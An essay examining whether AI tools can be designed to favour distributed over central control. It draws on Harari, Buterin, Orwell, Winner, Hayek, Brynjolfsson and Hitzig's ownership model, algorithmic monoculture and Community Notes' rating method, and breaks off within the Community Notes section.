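# Designing AI tools that favour distributed control, and whether technical design can shift power

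## What it means for a tool to favour distributed control

Some researchers and technologists argue that engineers can design AI tools that work better when many people control them than when a single body does, and that the spread of such tools would help limit the concentration of power. Most proposals for limiting that concentration rely on law, such as competition rules or licences for AI developers, but this one would make technical design part of the remedy.

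Power here means the ability to make decisions that bind others whether or not they agree. It becomes concentrated when a small group gains that ability over everyone else and few effective checks remain. In a centralised system, a single body holds the information and the right to decide. In a decentralised system, many separate parties hold information and make decisions, and none of them can overrule all the rest. Few real systems are entirely one or the other, partly because "centralised" can refer to at least three things: who owns a system, where it runs, and who may decide what it does.

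Ownership, location and the right to decide can easily differ in how widely they are distributed. A company can run its chatbot in data centres on four continents and still decide alone what the chatbot will refuse. A cooperative with thousands of owners can keep everything on one server in a basement. A single developer can produce an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), which a stranger can then run on a laptop and decide alone how to use. The right to decide matters most for power as defined above. Ownership and location matter because they make that right easier or harder to take away, since whoever runs the server can switch it off.

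### The argument since 2018

The historian Yuval Noah Harari described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data in his TED talk *Why fascism is so tempting* (2018) and, more fully, in his Atlantic essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. Concentrating them was inefficient with twentieth-century technology because nobody could process all the information fast enough, and Harari counts this among the reasons the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. Machine learning may remove this handicap, since it works better with more data. He argues that a government that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records with a central authority would have an immense advantage in medical research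 over societies that keep such records private. He told National Geographic (2018) that the advantage has swung between distributed and centralised systems like a pendulum, and that no law of nature gives it to the distributed ones.

Medical genetics is an example that favours central control, because so much of the value of the records comes from pooling them. Running a town or a business also depends on local knowledge, which people on the spot have and distant decision-makers lack. Harari does not try to measure how far the advantage of pooling would extend to such cases. He offers a mechanism and some examples, but not the more exact model of central control that economists supply.

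Harari drew a task for engineers from this, but he described it in two ways. In the talk, he asked them to make distributed data processing "at least as efficient" as the centralised kind. In the essay, he wanted to keep it *more* efficient, which assumes that it still has the lead. The difference matters because if the two kinds perform equally well, law, habit or preference will settle which one people use, whereas a distributed system that performs better could spread even where nobody cares about the politics. Besides better design, Harari also wanted rules on who may own data.

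A widely distributed system can still be centrally controlled. Harari imagines billions of AI doctors, each looking after one person, and points out that someone could update all of them within a split second. A single body could therefore change what every doctor recommends, and that body could be a company as well as a state. When Chris Anderson, who hosted the talk, asked about corporations, Harari replied that whoever controls the data is the real government, whatever people call it. Anderson objected that customers can leave a company more easily than citizens can overthrow a regime. Harari agreed in theory, but doubted that people would leave once a company could manipulate their desires without their noticing.

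Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, approached distributed control from the perspective of security. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, he proposed a philosophy called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he restated it as the view that people should speed up technologies that shift the balance between attack and defence towards defence, without handing more power to central authorities.

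Buterin sees a link between the two halves. He thinks small, free communities can survive where defence is easy, but where it is hard he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024), a podcast conversation with Rob Wiblin, he gave the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect its unusually liberal government, and contrasted it with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He also warns against pursuing either half alone. Spreading technology without caring about defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody who poses as a protector and then never leaves. Building defences under central control fails when the centre is the source of the danger, and he cites the years in which the World Health Organization did not acknowledge that Covid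 spreads through the air.

Buterin illustrates the kind of tool he has in mind with a fictional scene set in 2042. A person with an immune condition runs an open-source personal assistant (an AI system that advises or acts for one user) on her own device. During an outbreak, it recommends the restaurants with the safest air, based on readings from many thousands of participants. They use cryptographic methods to contribute the data with little risk that anyone can leak it or use it for another purpose. If this worked, it would address part of Harari's worry, because people could pool data without giving a single body control of it.

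d/acc has gaps as an argument about control. A tool can favour defence and still be centralised, like a missile shield under one general's command. Buterin told Wiblin that strong defence in some domains can make up for weak defence in others, but a reader who commented on the interview asked how, since good computer security does nothing against an engineered disease. The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be time to build all these defensive tools if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three. He therefore also discusses legal liability and a way to pause AI hardware.

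In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, offered up to $4 million in a call for proposals titled *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. The topics it listed included AI assistants "loyal to individuals as a counterweight to corporate power". Such an assistant would put its user's interests ahead of its provider's. The institute wanted design specifications for these assistants and plans for making them available to people. It told applicants not to equate democratisation with making AI capabilities widely available, and not to propose systems, even decentralised ones, that would probably transfer power from people to the AI.

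The institute funded 13 projects and summarises nine of them on the programme's page. None of the nine sets out to build a loyal assistant. The closest in spirit is perhaps a prototype by the organisation OpenMined that would let publishers and other data providers keep their content on their own machines, decide who may query it and be paid for each query.

The hope that a tool will favour distributed control can refer to three different properties: how well the tool performs, whether it helps the defender more than the attacker, and whose interests it serves. A design might have all three, but achieving one does not ensure the others.

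### Orwell, Mumford and Winner

The idea that some technologies favour the many and others the few is much older than AI. In his October 1945 article *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He credited the musket, which was simple enough to produce almost anywhere, with making the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complex, but they were cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight back. Tanks and bombing planes had the opposite effect. By his count, only five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939, and only three in 1945. He therefore thought the urgent question about the atomic bomb was how difficult it was to make.

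Orwell allowed that the rule has exceptions. He also wrote that an atomic bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might instead have plunged everyone back into barbarism. Anyone who wants to spread a powerful capability has to consider that second possibility.

The American writer Lewis Mumford (1964), in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, extended the contrast from weapons to production. He used "democratic technics" to mean small-scale methods that rely mainly on human skill and animal energy and remain under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, even when they involve machines. He dated the start of authoritarian technics to around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into work armies. He thought democratic technics were relatively weak, though resourceful and durable, and he would gladly have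 sacrificed some output to restore them. Mumford expressed no hope like Harari's that engineers can close the gap in efficiency.

Mumford also argued that people accept the centralised kind because of a "magnificent bribe". Modern industry offers everyone food, transport, medical care and entertainment in quantities that even the privileged few could hardly get before, on the condition that people take what the system provides, in the form and amount that suit it.

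The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, tried to make such claims more precise (other scholars have since disputed some of his historical examples). He argued that a technology can often be designed in different ways, and that particular features of the design determine who gains. One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so buying one made sense only for large growers. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although the harvest grew, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who had argued that this was a plot.

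Some technologies seem to leave much less room, and Winner distinguished a stronger and a weaker claim about them. On the stronger claim, a technology *requires* a certain form of authority, because it cannot operate in practice unless the people around it organise themselves in a particular way. His plainest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any government, democratic or not, must keep it under a rigid chain of command. He feared that nuclear power would have a similar effect if reactors came to run on recycled plutonium. Terrorists might steal the fuel, so governments would have reason to run background checks on workers and tap telephones, and after a theft the case for suspending ordinary rights could look overwhelming.

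The weaker claim is that a technology is *strongly compatible* with some form of authority but does not require it. Winner's example is solar energy. Its advocates said that building solar equipment in many scattered places makes far more engineering sense than building one huge plant, and that a local community can understand and manage such equipment. They did not say that solar power requires democracy. Winner doubted that it was democratic by nature, because its social effects would depend on the particular hardware and the institutions people set up around it.

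He also distinguished conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. A railway may need a hierarchy of managers, but it does not follow that the country needs one. The hope for solar energy concerned society outside the power system, so it depends on a further inference from how the system is run to how society is run.

For most of the AI designs under discussion, the most one can claim is that they are compatible with distributed control. An assistant on a user's own phone suits distributed control, but its maker can still send an update that changes its behaviour. Jay Stanley's *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025) makes the general point with older machines. Dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden documents, until manufacturers added marks that can link a printout to a particular machine. Broadcast television lends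 itself to despotic government, but free-speech and competition rules can neutralise much of that tendency. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, thought in 2022 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, looked like Orwell's tanks, but by 2025 he found this much less clear. He now watches how much it costs to train the models people want, whether those models run on local hardware, and how healthy open-source research remains.

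All this gives some reason to think about design early. Winner observed that people have the most freedom over a technology when they first introduce it, and that equipment, investment and habit then fix their choices in place.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The design argument needs three things to be true:

- A tool can perform better under distributed control than under central control.
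- People will build the tool, and enough of them will adopt it.
- Its adoption will move power away from the few.

If a tool has a 70 per cent chance of performing as claimed, a 70 per cent chance of being adopted if it performs, and a 70 per cent chance of shifting power if people adopt it, the chance of all three is about 34 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that a plan can be more likely than not to fail even when each step is likely to succeed.

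The claim about performance is a comparison, and it is easily confused with a weaker claim. Orwell's musket was cheap enough for many people to own, but it did not shoot straighter because many people owned one. The purpose of the tool also matters. Anyone can judge a program that predicts disease by its accuracy, no matter who runs it. But if an assistant is supposed to warn its user about manipulation, and the company doing the manipulating controls it, the user has reason to distrust its warnings however capable the software is. The claim looks strongest for tools like this assistant, because control by the user is part of what it means for them to work well.

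Good performance does not guarantee that a tool will be adopted. In the mid-1880s the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II put new moulding machines into his Chicago plant at an estimated cost of $500,000. They made worse castings at a higher cost than the earlier process. But unskilled men could run them, so he could get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines three years later, when the union was gone. Winner uses the case to show that owners sometimes choose a technology for the control it gives them. Users have their own reasons for staying with a central provider, as Mumford's bribe suggests. The Future of Life Institute treated adoption as a separate problem and invited proposals for bringing decentralised tools to a critical mass of users. People may also adopt a tool that performs no better than the alternatives if a law requires it, or a worse one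 if they value their independence enough.

A tool can work, spread everywhere and still leave power where it was, or concentrate it further. Orwell recalled that people had once expected radio to promote understanding between nations, but it ended up insulating them from one another. Millions of households owned a receiver, but whoever ran the transmitter still chose what they heard. Harari says much the same of the internet, which early enthusiasts expected to free people from centralised systems, and he was wary of similar promises about blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Software offers a closer precedent for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, most of the leading technology companies' core products already had open-source alternatives, yet the companies still amassed their power.

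## Why central control often works better, and what AI changes

Whether a tool can perform better under distributed control depends partly on how well central control performs, which economists have debated for a century. They first debated whether a government could plan a whole economy. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not, because without private owners there would be no market in factories and machines, and so no real prices for them. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself. Friedrich Hayek doubted that any board could have enough information.

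### Hayek's knowledge problem

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no one could possess all the facts needed to work out the best use of resources, though he conceded that someone who did could work it out by logic alone. Well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a machine is standing idle or that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Nearly everyone has some knowledge of this kind that others lack, and it is useful only if that person makes the decision or takes part in it.

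Hayek thought that much of the value of people's knowledge would be lost if they had to report it to a central planner. A planning board would need statistics, and statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, although such a difference may determine the best decision in a particular case. Circumstances also change from day to day, so somebody has to respond quickly. Harari blames the failures of central control in the twentieth century on slow processing, but on Hayek's account a faster computer would not have helped a planner who never received the facts.

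People on the spot have the opposite problem, since they know little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system, which lets many people adjust to a distant event without anyone giving an order. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. People who use tin then economise, though hardly any of them know what happened. Others look for substitutes, then for substitutes for the substitutes.

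Still, distributed control need not always win. Hayek wrote that the outcome depends on whether it is easier to give one authority all the scattered knowledge or to give individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. New technology could help with either, and planners have long hoped it would help with the first. As the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, but they balked at the cost.

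### A headquarters and its managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, reopen the question for transformative AI, by which they mean AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can do. They use a small mathematical model of ownership with a headquarters and two local managers. An example would be a chain with two cafés, where each café is an asset. Ownership matters because no contract can cover every contingency, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

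The parties first agree whether headquarters will own both cafés (the centralised arrangement) or each manager will own one (the decentralised arrangement). Each party then puts effort into something a contract cannot specify. A manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, while headquarters might improve the supply system. Finally they produce and divide the proceeds.

They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Each party receives the amount it would add by joining the business, averaged over every order in which the three could join. The share a manager can expect therefore depends partly on what that manager could achieve without some of the others, and this affects how much effort is worth making.

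Headquarters and the two managers can arrive in six orders. In two of them, a given manager comes last and completes the team, which then has both cafés no matter who owns them. In one order, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives. In the remaining three, the manager arrives before headquarters and has to work alone, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not allow the two managers to team up without headquarters. These cases therefore have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

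Two quantities then decide the comparison:

- The **coordination gain**, λ (lambda), is the number of times more that extra effort is worth when a team has both cafés to direct instead of one. It is at least 1.
- **Local autonomy**, α (alpha), is the value of a manager's extra effort when working alone with one café, as a fraction of its value when working with headquarters and the same café. It lies between 0 and 1.

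Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager and headquarters can use both even when the other manager is absent, which contributes λ*v*/6 to the manager's reward. A manager without a café can earn nothing alone. Under local ownership, the same partnership has only one café and contributes *v*/6, but the manager can also work alone, which adds α*v*/2. The manager therefore has the stronger incentive under central ownership if

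λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as strong an incentive when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. So if the condition holds, everybody puts in more effort under central ownership and the business produces more. With α = 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.6. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any coordination gain is enough to meet it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add local knowledge to the model by assuming that each café is useless without what its manager knows about it. If nobody can transfer this knowledge, headquarters gets nothing from the second café without its manager, even if it owns the building. The coordination gain therefore no longer affects the comparison, and headquarters has the same incentive under either arrangement. Managers who own their cafés can still fall back on working alone, so they try harder, and local ownership always yields more in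 this case. This is Hayek's conclusion, but it rests on who has reason to learn rather than who can make the best decision.

### What AI changes

AI can make local knowledge transferable. It can digitise old records and extract unwritten skills, for instance from transcripts of experienced workers. It can also find patterns that no human could list, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Headquarters can store and copy this knowledge cheaply. Once the knowledge about a café can move with the café, the comparison returns to λ > 1 + 3α, and central ownership may again work better.

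The other obstacle to central control is attention, since even a headquarters that received every fact could consider only some of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this by K, the number of local assets that headquarters can process. With N similar managers, central ownership yields more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten managers (N = 10), local autonomy of 0.2 and a coordination gain of 2, the second bracket is about 1.244, and only K varies.

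| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ | Does λ = 2 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11 | No |
| 6 | 2.07 | No |
| 7 | 1.78 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.24 | Yes |

The cafés and their managers are the same in every row. Better processing at headquarters is enough to meet the condition, which first happens at K = 7. AI raises K because models can take in longer documents at once, look up facts in large databases and run more cheaply.

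The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership yields more if λ exceeds the threshold, but either central or local ownership could yield more if λ falls short. At K = 6, for example, central ownership could still yield more if headquarters' own effort mattered enough. The table therefore shows where the model guarantees an advantage for the centre, not where local ownership becomes better.

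### Evidence from shops

Retailers used much simpler computers to move decisions to head office. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields built a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan." Walmart began linking all its stores to its Arkansas headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 it had a system that automatically generated orders for each store, and central managers decided what every store would stock.

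Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures for whole industries. Single-shop firms accounted for about half of American retail sales and employment in 1977, but only about a third in 2007. The four largest retailers' market share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Across the private sector, firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger, more in sales than in employment.

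The two company histories are good evidence for the mechanism because they show information moving to headquarters and the right to decide moving with it. The industry figures are harder to interpret because large chains also gain from buying in bulk, and because the fall in the share of single shops ended, as far as these data go, before modern machine learning. None of the evidence compares a central system with independent shops that had equally good tools. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do. In the abstract of the published chapter, they write that powerful AI "can shift" the best place for control, which is slightly more cautious than "shifts" in their September 2025 draft.

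Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect several things to limit centralisation. People may keep an advantage in rare cases for which there is little data, as radiologists do with unusual diseases, and in reading a face or handling an object. Signals take time to travel, so a trading program close to the exchange can react before a distant controller, and a rover on Mars must make some decisions alone. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can prevent data from being pooled, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or doctor. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence, however good the alternative is. They still expect decision-making to become much more centralised overall, because they think these exceptions will make up a shrinking share of the economy. They allow that local control may do better during turbulent periods, and that the transition could be long.

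### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Codifying what managers know does not help if the important knowledge does not exist yet. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, makes this objection to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. Its example is the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 even though the company's market research had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. More data about what consumers said they wanted would not have helped, because the product partly created its own demand. On this view, a planner cannot collect in advance the knowledge that entrepreneurs gain by trying things.

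The objection is strong against planning a whole economy but weaker against large companies. Morita was a senior executive who overruled his colleagues, so his decision isn't really an example of power at the edge of an organisation. A café chain could also test a new product in ten of its branches. The Walkman example supports having many organisations, large or small, that are free to try things. A reader of the Cosmos Institute's essay also objected that it judges planning by too high a standard, because even if perfect planning is impossible, governments could still plan far better than they do now and do a lot of damage in the process.

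The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that AI will struggle to predict the behaviour of systems whose parts influence one another, because nobody can gather enough data. This weakens the case for central plans that depend on confident predictions. It doesn't show that local people predict better, but a society may still benefit from having them try different approaches.

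Somebody also has to keep producing the knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model has only one round, so it leaves out what happens if AI weakens people's reasons to learn. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of investing, which requires both general knowledge of markets and specific knowledge of one's own income and tolerance for risk. People usually learn both together, and in doing so add to the general knowledge that everyone shares. In the model from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), sufficiently accurate AI advice can discourage this learning until general knowledge eventually vanishes.

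The advice in the model is personalised and of high quality, so giving everyone a personal adviser might be what causes the collapse. That result is therefore not a simple argument for distributed tools. Better ways of sharing what humans have learned always help in the model, which is a reason to pool knowledge but doesn't settle who should control the pool.

### Efficiency is not power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's results concern how much the business produces in total. The parties in their model choose the arrangement together, but real owners often choose for themselves and may value control for its own sake, as McCormick did with his moulding machines. An arrangement can also produce more in total but leave the managers weaker. A manager who owns a café can refuse headquarters' terms and carry on alone, perhaps less profitably, while one who owns nothing has no such fallback. So α, which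 measures lost efficiency in the model, also gives some indication of a manager's power to refuse.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss politics separately from the mathematics. Large firms can lobby, and those that run search engines or AI summaries can influence what the public reads. If AI reduces the rewards for learning, people may also invest less in their education, which could weaken democratic participation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether those in charge are accountable. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) also holds that the harm from centralisation depends on who is in control, but he considers decentralisation desirable and thinks achieving it may now require regulation, which Hayek's followers usually regard as part of the problem.

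People can accept that central control is often more efficient and still want distributed control, just as a country can keep an independent court that slows the government down. But they would then have to accept some loss of efficiency, which the design of the tools was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What a designer could change

The model suggests several places where a designer might intervene, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not present it as a guide to design. Processing capacity, K, is the least promising, since any general improvement in AI is likely to raise it. The others concern where knowledge goes and who can coordinate with whom.

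A designer could try to keep headquarters from obtaining what managers know by using software that learns on a manager's own computer and sends nothing back. If this works, local ownership always yields more in the model. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not mention that, under the model's equations, managers who own their cafés do equally well whether or not their knowledge can be transferred, while headquarters does worse if it cannot. Secrecy therefore puts local control ahead by making central control less productive, and total output may be lower than it could have been. With medical records, for example, the loss could be large. The case for secrecy is stronger if people stop learning once somebody else can copy what they learn, but the model does not include that effect.

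**AI could send central knowledge outward.** In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, his published comment on the paper, Avi Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to write down. In a franchise, many local decisions already follow a manual, while headquarters has the skills in marketing and managing supplies. If AI made those skills available to anyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow this way, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where coordination matters greatly and managers can do little alone.

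In the model, outward transfer would raise α. If α rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold with two managers would rise from 1.6 to 2.8, and a coordination gain of 2 would no longer guarantee that central ownership is better. With ten managers and a headquarters that can process all ten cafés, α would have to exceed about 0.82 to remove that guarantee. Managers' extra effort would then have to achieve more than four-fifths as much without headquarters' help as with it, which would be difficult in most businesses.

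Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. This shows that AI can replace some of what a larger organisation provides, but headquarters would have AI as well. He also expects AI to spread quickly, noting that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. But an assistant that headquarters can switch off does not increase α, because α measures what managers can do without headquarters.

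Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* combines outward transfer with keeping local knowledge local. The AI company wants organisations to own models and keep adapting them to what their staff learn, instead of letting an AI provider absorb a snapshot of that knowledge and sell everyone the same product. The essay cites Hayek in support but offers no measurements of whether models adapted this way outperform a single central one. Thinking Machines also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it makes tools for customising models.

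**Tools could let local parties coordinate directly.** The ban on teams of managers matters a great deal for tools that help people act together, because those tools would make such teams possible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have practical reasons for making managers coordinate through headquarters. Ten managers need only ten links to headquarters, but 90 if each has to send information to every other. Headquarters can also enforce agreements by threatening to cut a manager off from the whole network. AI might make the 90 links practical to maintain, for example if software agents handled most of the negotiation.

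One can work out what would follow with two managers. Let μ (mu) be the number of times more that a manager's extra effort is worth when the two managers combine their cafés without headquarters than when each works alone. In one of the six orders, a manager arrives to find only the other manager there, and the two can now cooperate. The threshold becomes

λ > 1 + 2α + μα.

If cooperation adds nothing, μ is 1 and the threshold is 1 + 3α, as in the original model. Raising μ to 2 lifts the threshold only from 1.6 to 1.8 when α = 0.2, but from 2.8 to 3.4 when α = 0.6. This is an inference from the model, not a result in the paper, but it suggests that direct coordination works best alongside outward transfer, since managers who can do little alone have little to combine.

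In slides for a September 2025 workshop with the same title as the paper, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) considered whether AI might empower the periphery as much as the centre. They answered "maybe", and pointed to evidence that single AI agents can beat complicated teams of them. But that evidence is about how to organise software for a given task, so it is weak evidence about whether separately owned businesses could coordinate with better tools.

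A hub could also help independent owners coordinate without taking over their assets. Goldfarb gives the examples of Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which supply small sellers with payment systems, logistics and analysis while the sellers run their own businesses. The formula for many managers excludes this possibility, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig credit headquarters with the coordination gain only if it owns the cafés. Otherwise, they treat it as dealing with one manager at a time until the whole team is complete.

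If a hub could instead achieve the same gain with any group of independent managers who had joined it, central ownership would have an advantage only when a manager was the first to join, which becomes rare as the number of managers grows. If the hub can process every café, the threshold is 1 + αN(N + 1)/2. For two managers this is again 1 + 3α. For ten managers with α = 0.2 it is 12, compared with 1.24 under the published formula. The real threshold could lie anywhere between the two, depending on how much a hub can coordinate without owning anything, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate.

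Such a hub can still hold power over the people who use it. A marketplace can exclude a seller or change its fees, while the seller can withdraw only one shop. Hayek's tin users depended on prices that no single company had to supply. To give AI users the same independence, a designer would have to find a way for them to keep coordinating when the company running the hub does not want them to.

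## When many separate systems do better than one

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model compares how much effort people make under central and local ownership. It leaves out another possible advantage of separate decision-makers, which is that they make different mistakes.

### Independent errors

Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than a single judge who is right 75 per cent of the time. A majority of five such judges would be right 83.7 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

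If the three judges always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, less often than the single better judge. Real judges usually share some mistakes but not all. Suppose all three copy one source in some cases and think independently in the rest. Their majority then beats the better judge only if they copy in fewer than about 40 per cent of cases. Judges must also do better than chance, because the majority of three independent judges who are each right 40 per cent of the time is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

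AI could weaken this advantage without changing who makes the decisions. Three doctors who consult the same chatbot still cast three votes, but their votes are less independent than if they had not consulted it.

### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when competing firms rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

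If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second must take the second name on the list. If it had ranked the candidates itself, its first choice would often have been someone else who was still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that this first choice is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate shared list. They also assume that the firm hiring second does better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate, because better people are left. They prove that, under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

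For example, suppose the model has three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings in which each extra pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. The firms' staff rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time.

| This firm uses | The other firm uses | Expected value of this firm's hire |
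|---|---|---|
| Own staff | Own staff | 1.241 |
| Algorithm | Own staff | 1.277 |
| Own staff | Algorithm | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if both had relied on their own staff.

The loss in this example is only about half a per cent, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5 per cent of the time, so a much better algorithm would be worth sharing. The theorem shows that a shared algorithm can do harm, but not that the harm is common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare". Sharing an algorithm also raises concerns beyond average quality. If every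 employer uses the same one, an applicant it misjudges may find no job anywhere, and a change in conditions can make all the employers fail at once.

### Local and global aggregators

A shared system can also affect what people believe. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. Each person starts with one observation about an unknown quantity, then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to. The AI takes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, and people mix its output into their own beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper measures how far the final belief is from the simple average of the initial observations.

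In one model, members of a majority and a minority listen mostly to their own group. Even without AI, the majority's observations get more than their fair share of weight. An AI that updates quickly then learns from beliefs it has already influenced, which can strengthen the distortion. If it updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no weighting of the two groups' data improves learning in all the environments considered. Slower updating makes such weightings possible. The test is demanding because the environments include every degree of reliance on the AI in each group, so failing it does not mean that a fast system always does harm.

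Acemoglu and colleagues then compare this global system with local ones. They now consider two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one of them, just as people in a region might know first-hand about its hospitals or its main industry. Each local AI learns from the group that is informed about its topic, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. The local systems improve learning on both topics compared with having no AI. Replacing them with a global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

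Suppose, for example, that the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are three times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Without AI, the majority's starting beliefs get about 74 per cent of the weight on both topics and the minority's get 26 per cent, even on the topic that only the minority knows about. Now suppose each topic has its own AI, which moves halfway towards current beliefs in every round. If people give a weight of 30 per cent to the AI for their own group's topic and 10 per cent to the other AI, the informed group's weight rises to about 85 per cent on the majority's topic and 53 per cent on the minority's. A global system treats both topics alike, so the two informed groups' weights always add up to 100 per cent, and raising one lowers the other.

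Much of this follows from the assumptions. Each local system is already set up to learn from the right group, while the global one has to weight the groups the same way for every topic. Uninformed people also start with a belief of zero instead of no belief, so they pull the final answer away from the truth. A company that could identify who knew about each topic might avoid the problem by training its system differently for each topic. The result favours specialised systems, but it doesn't depend on who owns them.

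### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, relies on the independent judgement of many volunteers. Some write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and others rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful, an approach known as bridging-based ranking. Twitter, as X was then called, began testing the feature in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

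Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method. The system scores a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this user is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the system works out from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term iₙ is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and the note appears only if iₙ is at least 0.40.

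The system chooses these values to make its predictions close to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint factors, so the system tends to explain a rating by shared viewpoint where it can.

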